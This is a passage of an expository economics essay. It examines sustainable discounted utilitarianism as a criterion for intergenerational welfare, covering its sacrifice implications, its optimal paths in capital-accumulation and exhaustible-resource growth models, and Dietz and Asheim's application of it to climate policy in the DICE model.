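SDU also violates the Pigou–Dalton principle from which HEF follows. If generation 0 in (3, 1, 5, 5, …) gives one unit of utility to generation 1, the stream becomes more equal, (2, 2, 5, 5, …), but its score falls from 3.24 to 3.08. Both generations are poorer than those that follow, so SDU counts both but discounts the later one. HEF does not protect generation 1 because it applies only when the entire future is poorer than the present.

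### How much the present may have to sacrifice

The criterion has a more serious drawback than indifference to waste. HEF requires only that (1.02, 1.01, 1.01, …) is no worse than (10, 1, 1, …), but every rule in the class ranks the first stream strictly higher. Their SDU scores are 1.01 and 1. Under SDU, a present generation at 10 should therefore accept a cut to 1.02 to raise everyone after it from 1 to 1.01. The ranking would be the same if the present generation started at 10,000, or if each later generation gained only 0.0001. DU scores the two streams at 1.014 and 4.6, and would rank the first higher only if δ were above about 0.9989.

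The defence is that infinitely many generations gain, and that each of them is worse off than the generation that makes the sacrifice, both before and after it. Their total gain exceeds any finite loss. Someone can still object to adding up such small benefits, since no later generation gains more than 1% while one generation loses nearly nine-tenths of what it had. This objection applies to utilitarian addition in general as much as to SDU.

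The defence holds for a finite future only if that future is long enough. In the example, the gains outweigh the loss only if there are more than 898 later generations, or over 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Diminishing returns shorten this period, but even with logarithmic utility it takes 230 generations, or almost 6,000 years. A gain of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 makes the required number roughly a hundred times larger. For any finite number of successors, some gain is too small to make up for the loss, yet the sacrifice is acceptable under SDU.

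The risk of extinction has a similar effect. If each generation has the same chance of being the last, the expected total gain is smaller than the loss when that chance is above about 0.11%.

Applying the SDU formula directly to a finite list of generations makes matters worse. Suppose there is only one later generation and the calculation starts from its utility. Then (10, 1) scores 1 and (1.02, 1.01) scores 1.01, so under the formula the present generation should give up 8.98 units to give its only successor 0.01 more. This is Hammond's original condition again, and the utilitarian argument for HEF no longer applies.

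SDU also goes further than HEF, which requires the present to remain better off than its successors after the sacrifice. The stream (0, 2, 2, …) has an SDU score of 1.2, which is higher than the score of 1 for (10, 1, 1, …). SDU therefore favours reducing the present from 10 to 0 to raise everyone else from 1 to 2. This takes the present generation from best off to worst off, so the sacrifice cannot be defended on the grounds that everyone who gains is poorer. Both maximin and DU would reject the change.

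Asheim describes SDU as limiting the obligation to save for a better-off future. It does, but the limit depends on δ. SDU rejects the cut to 0 if δ is below 0.5 and accepts it if δ is higher. The axioms give no guidance on which δ to choose.

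## Economies that accumulate capital or use up a resource

Asheim and Mitra objected to the paths that are best under DU in models of economic growth, so they also judged SDU by the paths that are best under it in such models. A growth model specifies what an economy can produce from its stocks, and therefore which well-being streams are possible. The optimum under a criterion is the possible stream with the highest score. In the three economies below, population is constant, no generation is the last, and a generation's well-being equals its consumption.

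Whenever the DU optimum never falls, its SDU score equals its DU score. No other possible stream can match that score under SDU, because a stream's SDU score is never higher than its DU score. DU and SDU can therefore have different optimal paths only if the DU optimum falls at some date.

### Constant productivity

In the simplest model, known as the AK economy, a generation that inherits k units of capital has A × k units to divide between its own consumption and the capital it leaves behind, where A is gross productivity. If A is 1.25, capital of 100 becomes 125, so a generation can consume 25 and pass on 100.

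A unit saved gives the next generation A units. Under DU, a generation should save until the last unit it consumes adds as much utility as the A units would add later, discounted by δ. If η is constant, an extra unit at level x is worth x^(−η), and this condition fixes the growth rate of well-being:

g = (δA)^(1/η) − 1

Well-being grows if A is above 1/δ and shrinks if A is below it. With δ = 0.9, 1/δ is about 1.11. The table shows one economy with A above this value and one with A below it, both with η = 2 and initial capital of 100.

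| | A = 1.25 | A = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest constant level | 25 | 2 |
| Generation 0 under DU | 18.9 | 6.2 |
| Growth per period under DU | +6.1% | −4.2% |
| Generation 0 under SDU | 18.9 | 2 |
| Growth per period under SDU | +6.1% | 0 |

In the productive economy, generation 0 consumes about a quarter less than the sustainable level, and generation 5 is the first to consume more than 25. In the unproductive economy, every generation consumes 2 under SDU. Under DU, generation 0 consumes three times the sustainable level by running down its capital, generation 27 is the first to consume less than 2, and generation 100 consumes less than 0.1.

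In the unproductive economy, the DU path declines towards zero. A stream's SDU score cannot exceed the level towards which it declines, so this path cannot be the SDU optimum. Ruling out all other paths takes a further argument, which Asheim and Mitra base on prices. A unit saved becomes A units one period later, so providing one unit t periods from now requires saving (1/A)ᵗ units today. This amount is the price of the later unit. When A is at most 1/δ, these prices fall no faster than the DU weights δᵗ.

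Suppose some other stream had an SDU score at least as high as the constant stream's. SDU scores never fall over time and never exceed DU scores, so from every date on, the other stream's DU score would also have to be at least as high as the constant stream's. Because each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the last, the other stream's δ-weighted average consumption would have to be at least the constant level from every date on, and strictly more from date 0. The prices give later consumption at least as much relative weight as δ does, so the other stream would cost more than the constant one, which already uses the economy's whole budget.

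### Diminishing returns to capital

In the AK economy, the hundredth machine is as productive as the first. In the Ramsey economy, each addition to capital yields less than the one before, and the return approaches zero as capital grows. Suppose that capital k produces √k in each period and does not wear out. Capital of 9 produces 3, and capital of 100 produces 10. The return on a small addition to capital falls from about 16.7% at 9 to 5% at 100.

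The modified golden rule identifies the amount of capital at which this return exactly offsets discounting:

δ × (1 + return on an extra unit) = 1

With δ = 0.9, the required return is 11.1%. In the example, capital earns this return when the stock is 20.25, which sustains well-being of 4.5. Under DU, an economy that starts with less capital saves, because its return is higher, and its well-being rises towards 4.5. If it starts with more, its return is lower and it runs its capital down. For example, with initial capital of 100, well-being begins above 10 and falls towards 4.5.

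SDU recommends the same growth path for the poorer economy. But if the economy starts at or above the modified golden rule, SDU keeps capital intact and well-being constant, for the same reason as in the unproductive AK economy. With capital of 100, every generation gets 10.

The dividing line depends heavily on δ. At δ = 0.99, the required return is about 1%, which corresponds to capital of 2,450 and well-being of 49.5. An economy with capital of 100 would then grow almost fivefold under SDU, but at δ = 0.9 it would not grow.

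Stopping growth at a capital of 100 forgoes gains for later generations. If generation 0 saved one more unit, every later generation would gain about 0.05. An undiscounted utilitarian would accept this because the total gain is unlimited. But with δ = 0.9, all later generations together have nine times the weight of generation 0, so their gain counts for about 0.45, less than generation 0's loss of 1.

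Asheim and Mitra regard this as a merit. They cite Rawls, Dasgupta and Heal for the view that poor societies have more reason to give up present consumption for future consumption, while rich ones should put equality first. They also see it as an answer to the economist Larry Epstein's dilemma that an economy must choose between development and equity. But under SDU, whether a society counts as poor depends on δ and the return to further saving rather than on living standards. In an AK economy with A = 1.25, the optimal growth rate under SDU is 6.1% a period however rich everyone has become.

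### An exhaustible resource

The Dasgupta–Heal–Solow economy, named after Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Robert Solow, adds a resource that exists in a fixed amount, such as a mineral. Production needs both capital and the resource. Because the resource is limited, its use must decline over time, and output can be maintained only if capital grows enough to compensate.

Suppose that yearly output is the square root of capital times the fourth root of resource use, and that the economy starts with capital of 100 and 40 units of the resource. At first, using one unit a year gives output of 10, of which people consume 7.5 and invest 2.5. After 40 years, capital has doubled to 200 and half the resource is gone, but a quarter of a unit a year is now enough to produce 10. If resource use keeps falling so that output stays at 10, the total ever used is exactly 40, and consumption of 7.5 lasts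 forever. Investment always equals resource use times what an extra unit of the resource would produce, which is known as Hartwick's rule.

The return on capital falls from 5% at the start to 2.5% after 40 years, and approaches zero as capital grows and the resource dwindles. It also approaches zero on every other path that keeps consumption above some positive floor. Under DU, consumption can stay level or grow only while the return is at least as high as the discount rate, which is positive for any δ below 1. The return eventually drops below that rate, and from then on DU favours consuming more now and less later. With δ = 0.99, this happens after about 160 years on the constant path in the example.

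Benchekroun and Withagen, in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, found an exact formula for the DU path in a version of this economy. With logarithmic utility, if the resource is abundant relative to capital or the discount rate is low enough, consumption rises to a peak and then declines. Lowering the discount rate can delay the peak by any length of time but never removes it. Below a certain discount rate, consumption even starts below the highest level that could be sustained forever. Early generations then save more than sustainability requires and their living standards rise, but later generations on the same path still end up poor.

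SDU recommends the stream with the highest DU score among those that never fall. In this stream, well-being may rise for a time and then stays constant forever. Whether it rises depends on what Asheim and Mitra call the economy's long-run discount factor. They calculate this factor from the prices at which the economy could exchange consumption between dates along the constant path. It is the total price of one unit of consumption for each generation after the first, divided by the total price of one unit for each generation including the first.

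In the example, generation 0 must give up about 39.5 units of consumption to raise every later generation's consumption by one unit, so the long-run discount factor is 39.5/40.5, or about 0.975. Giving up one unit therefore raises consumption in every later generation by about 0.025. At δ = 0.9, later generations together have nine times generation 0's weight, so their weighted gain is about 0.23, less than the one unit lost, and SDU keeps consumption at 7.5 from the start. At δ = 0.99, they have 99 times its weight and the weighted gain is about 2.5, so SDU accepts the sacrifice and begins with a phase of growth. Growth stops once capital is so large, and the resource so scarce, that the long-run discount factor has risen to δ.

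The test uses gains for the whole future because making one generation richer than those after it does not raise welfare under SDU. Lending to the next generation alone would return 5%, enough to justify the loan under DU at δ = 0.96. But only generation 1 would benefit, and its gain would not count under SDU because later generations would still have 7.5.

All of this assumes that some positive level of consumption can last forever. *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model* (2012) identifies exactly which technologies allow this. If output is capital to the power α times resource use to the power β, α must be greater than β, as it is in the example. Where no positive level can last, SDU gives hardly any guidance, because every bounded stream keeps returning to levels near zero and so receives the same lowest possible score, however many generations it provides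 for.

### Four tests

In *Sustainable growth*, Asheim uses these economies to compare SDU with its rivals. He was responding to the economist John Roemer, who had proposed making the present generation as well off as possible on condition that well-being grows at a fixed rate for ever. Roemer argued that a generation may waive its own right to be as well off as its successors, but may not waive theirs. Asheim shares that position and builds it into the last of his four tests:

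- Effective: the criterion selects a single path, and later generations have no reason to depart from it.
- Non-wasteful: no generation could have more without another having less.
- Flexible: the growth rate responds to what the economy can do.
- Sustainable: no later generation is worse off than the present one.

To make the comparison fair, he sets the parameters of each criterion so that the same growth rate is optimal under all of them in one AK economy. He then keeps the parameters fixed and changes the economy. The comparison includes RDU, which discounts generations by their rank from worst off to best off, the Calvo criterion, which ranks streams by their lowest DU score from any generation's standpoint, and a criterion of Chichilnisky's, which averages the DU score and the utility that a stream approaches in the far future.

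| Criterion | AK, high A | AK, low A | Ramsey, little capital | Ramsey, much capital | Exhaustible resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed growth rate | Not flexible | No optimum | No optimum | No optimum | No optimum |
| Undiscounted utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes in some cases | Passes in some cases | Passes in some cases |
| DU | Passes | Not sustainable | Passes | Not sustainable | Not sustainable |
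| Chichilnisky | Passes | No optimum | Passes, with a proviso | Not sustainable | No optimum |
| SDU, RDU and Calvo | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Roemer's rule fails outside the productive AK economy because other economies cannot grow at the chosen rate. The Ramsey and resource economies cannot sustain any constant positive growth rate forever.

The problem with undiscounted utilitarianism is instead that some economies have no optimal path under it. To match growth of 6.1% at A = 1.25 without discounting, η must be about 3.8. This value also works well at A = 1.02, where the rule recommends growth of about 0.5%. But in a continuous-time Ramsey economy with output of k^α, the rule requires saving 1/η of output, or about 26%. If α is below that share, capital accumulates without end and no path is optimal. In the resource economy, an optimum exists only if η is above (1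 − β)/(α − β). This threshold is 4.5 when α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so an η of 3.8 is too low.

The Chichilnisky criterion has no optimum in either the unproductive AK economy or the Ramsey economy. In the unproductive AK economy, this is because following the declining DU path for one more period before switching to growth always raises the score, but following it forever does not. The table entries show the outcome when each generation chooses its own saving and anticipates its successors' choices.

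The Calvo criterion also passes only with a qualification, because its best plan is not time consistent when the resource economy starts with a phase of growth. The first generation of the constant phase would like the next one to be richer still, but that generation would share the extra with its own descendants. Asheim counts this as a pass because the economy follows the SDU path if each generation takes this sharing into account.

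### Judging a criterion by its choices

Asheim accepts that his method is a form of intuitionism, in which one starts from convictions about what a society should do in particular circumstances and looks for a criterion that yields those choices. The method keeps the criteria from being judged in the abstract, and it exposes real defects, such as rules that yield no recommendation. It also helps explain DU's popularity. In productive economies without scarce resources, discounting doesn't harm future generations, so anyone who has only such economies in mind can use DU without regret.

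SDU's success is weaker evidence in its favor than it appears in the table, because SDU was designed to prevent the decline that DU recommends, and the sustainability test checks for that decline. Someone who thinks a small decline from great wealth is acceptable will not count one as a failure. The flexibility test is also lenient. SDU passes because its growth rate changes with A above 1/δ, even though the rate is zero for every A below 1/δ.

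Matching the criteria in a single economy also doesn't determine δ and η. With δ = 0.9 and η = 2, SDU recommends growth of 6.1% at A = 1.25, but δ = 0.95 and η = 2.92 give the same rate. At A = 1.10, the first pair recommends no growth and the second recommends 1.5% a period. Asheim notes that convictions about a second economy would settle both parameters. The undiscounted rule's failures also depend on the matching, since a higher η would give it an optimum in more economies. Asheim and Buchholz had already shown how much one can change that rule's recommendations by choosing U freely, so it matters that the parameters are fixed in advance.

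The most serious limitation is that the tests cover only the best path. SDU, RDU and the Calvo criterion all lead to the same path in these economies, so the tests give no reason to prefer one of them. The tests also do not reveal SDU's indifference to benefits that reach only a present generation that is better off than later ones, because the SDU optimum in all three economies is unique and wastes nothing. Governments, however, usually compare a few imperfect policies, so a criterion's ranking of second-best streams matters as much as its optimum.

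### When technology changes

The productive possibilities in these economies stay the same over time, but technical progress can allow well-being to last under DU. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) studies an economy with growing knowledge and a resource that may renew itself. If the resource's renewal rate is lower than society's discount rate, well-being can last under DU only if knowledge grows fast enough to offset depletion, or if production comes to depend less on the resource.

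Changing technology can also cause the dips in the SDU optimum that Asheim and Mitra mention, as a simple example in the AK economy shows. Let δ be 0.9 and η be 2 again, and suppose that A is 1.02 for one period and 1.25 ever after. The DU optimum falls by 4.2% from generation 0 to generation 1 and then grows by 6.1% a period. Every generation, including generation 0, is still worse off than its future as a whole. The stream therefore has the same score under both rules and is also the SDU optimum.

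Even if the unproductive phase lasts six periods and well-being falls by 23% in total, the DU path is still the SDU optimum. With a seventh period, generation 0 would be better off than its future on the DU path, and the path's SDU score would drop below its DU score.

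## Climate policy when the future may be poorer

Most economic models of climate change assume enough growth to make later generations far richer than people today, even after damage from warming. If that outcome were certain, SDU would agree with DU about climate policy. Dietz and Asheim applied SDU to climate policy because the outcome is uncertain. If warming is severe enough, living standards could rise for a century or two and then fall, and the two rules would put very different values on preventing the decline.

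SDU, as Asheim and Mitra defined it, scores one stream at a time and does not account for changes in population. Dietz and Asheim therefore had to extend it before they could use it.

### A growing population

Let xₜ now be consumption per person in period t, and let Nₜ be the number of people. DU welfare becomes

w₀ = Σ δᵗNₜU(xₜ) / Σ δᵗNₜ

where both sums run over all periods. This is the average utility of everyone who will ever live, with each person's weight shrinking the later they live. If everyone has the same utility, the score still equals that utility.

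The present generation's share of the total weight is s₀ = N₀ / Σ δᵗNₜ. In the SDU formula, s₀ takes the place of 1 − δ:

W₀ = min{s₀U(x₀) + (1 − s₀)W₁, W₁}

The first generation's share of the total weight, s₀, is 1 − δ when the population is constant and smaller when it grows. For example, if δ is 0.5 and the population doubles after the first period and then stays the same, s₀ falls from a half to a third. If the first generation has utility 1 and everyone later has utility 4, the score is 3 instead of 2.5.

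The formula divides by the number of people because, if it compared total utilities, a future with many poor people could count as better off than a smaller and richer present.

Dietz and Asheim adopt classical utilitarianism, the usual choice in climate economics, which adds up every person's utility. They take population as given, so dividing by it does not affect how DU ranks policies within any one outcome. It would if a policy could cause or prevent extinction, as in the comparison in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020). Population does differ between the random outcomes in Dietz and Asheim's model, but each outcome gets the same weight however many people live in it, which departs slightly from adding up everyone's utility.

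### Scoring outcomes before averaging them

A policy with uncertain effects can lead to many possible utility streams. Ex post evaluation scores each stream and then averages the scores, weighted by probability. Ex ante evaluation first averages each generation's utility across the possible outcomes, again weighted by probability, and then scores the resulting stream. The order makes no difference under DU, which only takes weighted averages, but it can change the result under SDU.

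For example, let δ be 0.5, and suppose the present generation has utility 2 and all later generations will have either 5 or 1, with equal probability. Under SDU, the good outcome, (2, 5, 5, …), scores 3.5 and the bad one, (2, 1, 1, …), scores 1, so the ex post score is 2.25. Ex ante evaluation gives later generations their average utility of 3, and the resulting stream, (2, 3, 3, …), scores 2.5. The present is worse off than the future in this averaged stream, even though it may turn out to be better off.

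The ex post score is lower than the ex ante score whenever the present could turn out worse off than the future but could also turn out better off. At each step SDU takes the smaller of two numbers, and the average of the smaller numbers cannot exceed the smaller of the two averages. Ex post evaluation therefore gives more weight to the possibility of a catastrophe.

Dietz and Asheim choose ex post evaluation because the people who would live after severe climate change are different from those who would live without it. Ex ante evaluation builds on the expected utility of individuals who face a gamble. But no individual in a future generation faces an even chance of a good or a bad life, so the average of 5 and 1 does not describe anybody's prospects.

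This argument does not apply to people who are already alive, since they are the same people in every outcome. The study's periods are only ten years long, so many people live through several. Dietz and Asheim set this aside because they consider the differences between generations more important. They also leave open which approach fits SDU better in theory, since neither yet has an axiomatic basis.

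### A choice that reverses with time

A drawback of ex post evaluation is that it makes SDU time inconsistent under risk, although SDU is time consistent without risk. Dietz and Asheim illustrate this with two policies, again with δ = 0.5. Policy A gives every generation a utility of 1. Policy B also gives 1 in periods 0, 1 and 2, but from period 3 on everyone has either 5 or 0, with equal probability.

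| Period of evaluation | B if things go well | B if things go badly | Average for B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |

In period 0, A is better. If society waits until period 2, B is better, although nobody has learned anything new about the odds.

The reversal comes from the bad outcome, in which SDU ignores the utility of 1 in periods 0, 1 and 2. Choosing B in period 0 therefore wastes the utility of three generations if things go badly. By period 2, only one of those generations still counts in the calculation. The good outcome is also closer by then, so it is discounted less. Ex ante evaluation avoids the reversal here because it gives B a score of about 1.19 in period 0 and 1.75 in period 2, so B is better throughout. But Dietz and Asheim note that ex ante evaluation can be inconsistent over time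 in other cases.

Society could restore consistency by continuing to count past generations, so that a decision in period 2 still uses the scores from period 0. The choice would then depend on how well off those generations were. Suppose generations 0 and 1 had a utility of 0 instead of 1. Judged from period 0, A would score 0.25 and B 0.375, so society in period 2 should choose B. If those generations had a utility of 1, it should choose A, even though the options for everyone alive in period 2 or later are the same in both cases. Dietz and Asheim think this dependence may be unattractive and accept the inconsistency instead. A government that uses their version of SDU to plan a century of emissions cuts should therefore expect a later government to revise the plan, even if both apply the same rule to the same evidence.

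### The climate model and its uncertain inputs

Dietz and Asheim use William Nordhaus's Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE). The world economy in DICE produces output from capital, labour and growing productivity. Production releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and warming destroys part of the output. Society can reduce the damage by spending some of its output on emissions cuts. The 2007 version of the model runs in ten-year steps from 2005 to 2395, and Dietz and Asheim assume that consumption per person stays at its 2395 level forever.

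Without climate damage, consumption per person in DICE rises from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105 and more than $80,000 in 2205. Damage would have to destroy over nine-tenths of output in 2205 to leave people then as poor as people in 2005. But SDU can diverge from DU at much lower levels of damage. If people in 2205 have $40,000 each and their successors have $30,000 from then on, SDU gives no weight to the consumption of people in 2205, even though all of them are much richer than people were in 2005.

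Whether such a decline happens depends on the inputs. Dietz and Asheim treated eight of them as uncertain and drew 1,000 random combinations, with the draws spread evenly over each input's range.

| Uncertain input | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial productivity growth | 0.92% a year | 0.4 points |
| Long-run world population | 8.6 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Yearly fall in emissions per unit of output | 0.7% | 0.2 points |
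| Total fossil fuels | 6,000 billion tonnes of carbon | 1,200 billion tonnes |
| Initial price of a technology that ends emissions | $1,170 per tonne of carbon | $468 |
| Share of atmospheric carbon that the upper ocean absorbs each decade | 0.189 | 0.017 |
| Climate sensitivity | 3 °C (median) | Skewed towards high values |
| Damage coefficient | 0.082 | 0.028 |

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In his own risk analysis, Nordhaus used a normal distribution, which puts the chance of a sensitivity above 6.3 °C at only about 0.1%. Several estimates that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) compiled in 2007 put it at 5–10%. Dietz and Asheim chose a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of high values and puts the chance at 3%. The economist Martin Weitzman held a more alarming view. He put the chance of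 a sensitivity above 10 °C at 1%, compared with about 0.1% under the lognormal distribution.

The other major change concerns the damage function, which converts warming of T degrees into lost output. In the standard version of DICE, the share of output that remains is 1/(1 + 0.0028T²). Warming of 5 °C, about the difference between the last ice age and today, then costs only 6% of output, and it takes around 18 °C to destroy half. Following Weitzman, Dietz and Asheim added a term in the seventh power of temperature:

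share of output left = 1/(1 + 0.0028T² + (aT)⁷)

where a is the damage coefficient. (They print the last term as aT⁷, but the losses they report follow only if the power applies to a as well.) The seventh power hardly matters at 2 or 3 °C, where studies of particular sectors offer some guidance, and grows very quickly after that. At the mean value of a, 5 °C costs about 7% of output and half is gone at roughly 11 °C. If a is three standard deviations above its mean, 5 °C costs about 25% and 6 °C costs half. Nobody had good evidence for damage at such temperatures. Dietz and Asheim chose the range to span the views of Nordhaus and Weitzman.

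### What emissions cuts are worth

The study compares business as usual with two schedules of emissions cuts. One limits carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million (ppm), twice its pre-industrial concentration, and the other to 420 ppm, one and a half times that concentration. The discount rate on utility is 2% a year, which makes δ about 0.82 per decade. The value of η is 2, and society saves 22% of its output under every policy.

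Differences in welfare are hard to interpret in units of utility, so Dietz and Asheim convert each score into stationary equivalent consumption, the level of consumption per person that would give the same score if everyone had it forever. With η = 2, utility can take the form −1/x. If half the weight in a stream is on people who consume 2 and half is on people who consume 6, the stationary equivalent is 3, below the average of 4. The table shows the percentage change in stationary equivalent consumption compared with business as usual.

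| Limit on carbon dioxide | Rule | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm | SDU | −0.13 | 4.70 | 0.72 |
| 560 ppm | DU | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 420 ppm | SDU | −1.69 | 3.83 | 0.51 |
| 420 ppm | DU | −1.70 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

The 560 ppm limit is worth more than twenty times as much under SDU as under DU. The 420 ppm limit produces a loss under DU but a substantial gain under SDU. The looser 560 ppm limit still has the higher mean gain under both rules, so SDU does not simply favour the strictest policy.

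The difference comes from outcomes in which consumption falls. The chance that consumption per person falls from one decade to the next is small under all three policies and nearly the same during the first hundred years, partly because some declines have nothing to do with emissions policy. For example, about one draw in a hundred starts with shrinking productivity. In one of the 1,000 draws, the cost of meeting the 420 ppm limit makes consumption fall earlier than it otherwise would. In the 22nd century, the chance of a decline rises markedly under business as usual but stays roughly steady with either limit.

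These means average percentage gains across draws, so they can rank policies differently from expected welfare. Ex post evaluation averages the welfare scores themselves, which gives more weight to draws with low consumption. Suppose a policy raises the stationary equivalent from 1 to 1.5 in a poor outcome and lowers it from 10 to 4 in an equally likely rich one. The average percentage change is −5%, but with η = 2 expected welfare rises. The means still indicate how much the choice of rule matters, but a small negative mean under DU does not prove that a policy lowers expected welfare.

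### A few disastrous draws

The mean gain from the 560 ppm limit under SDU is 4.70%, far above the 95th percentile of 0.72%. The gain is 0.72% or less in at least 950 of the 1,000 draws, and the two rules nearly agree in a typical draw. For the mean to reach 4.70%, the gains in the remaining draws, at most 50, must average at least 80%. For the 420 ppm limit, the corresponding average is at least 67%.

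Such large gains are possible because a stream's final consumption level, here that of 2395, caps its SDU score. Suppose consumption per person under business as usual is $20,000 until 2395 and $2,000 from then on, and emissions cuts would keep it at $20,000 forever. Under DU with a constant population, everyone from 2395 on together has only about 1/2,300 of the total weight, so preventing the collapse raises stationary equivalent consumption by 0.4%. Under SDU, the stationary equivalent rises from $2,000 to $20,000, a gain of 900%. Five such draws among the 1,000 would add 4.5 percentage points to the mean, almost all of the reported gain.

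Dietz and Asheim point out the role of these rare draws and take it as a sign that concerns about uncertainty and fairness between generations are closely linked in climate policy. That seems right, but the dependence on rare draws also makes the 4.70% figure fragile, because another sample of 1,000 draws could contain a few more or fewer disasters and produce quite a different mean. The assumption that consumption stays constant after 2395 hardly affects DU, but under SDU it can determine the score of an entire stream. If people recovered from a collapse in the 25th century, the SDU gain from preventing it would be much smaller.

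Another weakness is that each policy follows the same schedule in every draw, so business as usual continues even if climate sensitivity turns out to be 8 °C. Real governments would probably respond once the damage became severe, though perhaps too late, since carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time. To the extent that they could still prevent a collapse, the comparison with business as usual overstates the value of early cuts.

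### The discount rate and the best schedule

Dietz and Asheim repeated the comparison with discount rates from 0 to 5% a year. At a rate of zero the two rules agree, because only the final level of consumption counts. The mean gain there is 32.9% for the 560 ppm limit and 95% for the 420 ppm limit. Both gains fall steeply as the rate rises. They eventually become negative under DU but stay positive up to 5% under SDU.

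The SDU gains persist across values of δ because a stream that ends at its lowest level gets the same SDU score whatever the value of δ. This matters to the dispute about discounting because economists who wanted strong climate policy had often defended it with a near-zero rate of pure time preference, as Stern did in his 2007 review. Dietz and Asheim show that one can reject such a low rate and still find the 420 ppm limit better than business as usual.

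They also calculated the best schedule of emissions cuts under each rule, using a discount rate of 2% and choosing the best level of saving as well. This was hard to compute, so they used only 250 draws and a search algorithm that improves trial solutions step by step. The best schedule under SDU cuts emissions by at least as much as the best under DU in every period, and by considerably more in the second half of this century and in the next. But if only a few draws in a thousand are decisive, a sample of 250 may contain just one or two of them, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

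Even under SDU, yearly emissions on the best schedule keep rising for at least a hundred years, though much less than under business as usual. Dietz and Asheim attribute this to the 2% discount rate. In most draws the future is richer, so SDU discounts it just as DU does, while the cost of cuts to the present counts in full. At least with the inputs of 2007, then, SDU does not justify rapid cuts at an ordinary discount rate.

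### How climate estimates have changed

Those inputs are now out of date. The study based its climate sensitivity distribution on evidence in the IPCC's 2007 report, which gave a likely range of 2–4.5 °C and about a 17% chance of a higher value. The IPCC's 2021 report gives a very likely range of 2–5 °C, meaning a probability of at least 90% (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*). The study's lognormal distribution leaves about 25% outside that range, with roughly 10% above 5 °C and 15% below 2 °C. A distribution that fits the newer range would contain fewer of the extreme draws that make SDU and DU give different results.

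Scientists still disagree about the value of climate sensitivity. Boardman and colleagues cite one recent estimate of about 2.2 °C, based on the cooling effect of aerosols, and another of 4.5 °C, based on changes in how much sunlight the Earth reflects. They estimate a related measure, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Their estimate is 1.81 °C, only slightly higher than earlier ones, even after including the record heat of 2023 and 2024. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, also favour the middle of the range.

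Expected emissions have also fallen. According to IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time*, the highest of the new scenarios for climate research has emissions of 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, about half as much as the highest scenario of the previous generation. That makes extreme warming this century less likely. It is weaker evidence about the 22nd century and later, when most of the declines in the study occur. But the 420 ppm limit has become harder to meet, because the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide is now higher than that.

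Estimates of climate damage have risen. The US Environmental Protection Agency raised its preferred value for the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, from $51 to $190, as Shimberg (2023) reports in *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon*. The new figure was the first to include deaths from climate change. Nordhaus and Lint Barrage also revised the damage estimates and the carbon cycle in the 2023 version of DICE, according to Mirova's *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*. Higher damage at moderate temperatures makes emissions cuts more valuable under both discounted utilitarianism and sustainable discounted utilitarianism. The gap between the two rules depends on whether damage at high temperatures could be large enough to reverse growth, which is still the part of the damage function with the least evidence.

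The SDU gain could now be larger or smaller than 4.70%, because lower emissions and a narrower range for climate sensitivity reduce the chance of a collapse, while higher damage increases it. One would have to run the analysis again with current inputs to find out.

### Other criteria in climate models

No such rerun seems to exist. No title among the works that cite Dietz and Asheim in the economics database RePEc suggests a second application of SDU to climate policy. Most work on the social cost of carbon does not question the welfare criterion. In *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy*, Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) examined 515 studies with original estimates and found that nearly half of the recent ones use a single discount rate. In the United States, the estimates have lost their official role for now, because an executive order of January 2025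 directed federal agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025, *How Should We Value the Future?*).

In *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017) apply a related criterion, the Chichilnisky criterion, in DICE, using utility in 2200 to stand for the far future. Their result depends almost entirely on the weights. In their standard DU run, warming reaches about 3.5 °C by the end of the 22nd century. Giving the far future a weight of 1/60, equal to that of each of the model's 60 periods, changes nothing. The best policy becomes slightly stricter only when the weight on the discounted sum falls to a billionth. At a hundred-billionth, the best policy is to end all emissions in 2015, which keeps warming to about 1 °C. Botzen and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers no clear way to choose the weight.

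The Chichilnisky criterion gives extra weight to the far future even when the future is rich. SDU needs no such weight, because when discounting stops depends on how the present compares with the future. Botzen and colleagues use the expected value of every input instead of random draws, and consumption in DICE then keeps growing. In that case, SDU would lead to the same policy as DU, while the Chichilnisky criterion can require large sacrifices from the present to benefit much richer people.

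The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion is a weighted average of the discounted sum of utilities and the utility of the worst-off generation. Tol (2013), in *Climate policy with Bentham–Rawls preferences*, compares it with the discounted sum alone. If utility never falls, the mixed criterion implies weaker climate policy in the near term, because the present generation is the worst off and bears the cost of cutting emissions. If utility falls over time, it implies stronger policy. If a fall is possible but not certain, Tol concludes that the mixed criterion probably still implies weaker policy than the discounted sum.

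Dietz and Asheim found the opposite for SDU, where even a small chance of decline makes the best policy stricter. The results differ because, in the likely case of continued growth, the mixed criterion gives the poorer present generation more weight than DU does. This can outweigh its extra concern for the future in the unlikely case of decline. SDU gives the present the same weight as DU if growth continues, so nothing offsets its concern for a poorer future. Someone who wants to protect the poorest generation, whichever it is, may prefer the mixed criterion for this reason.

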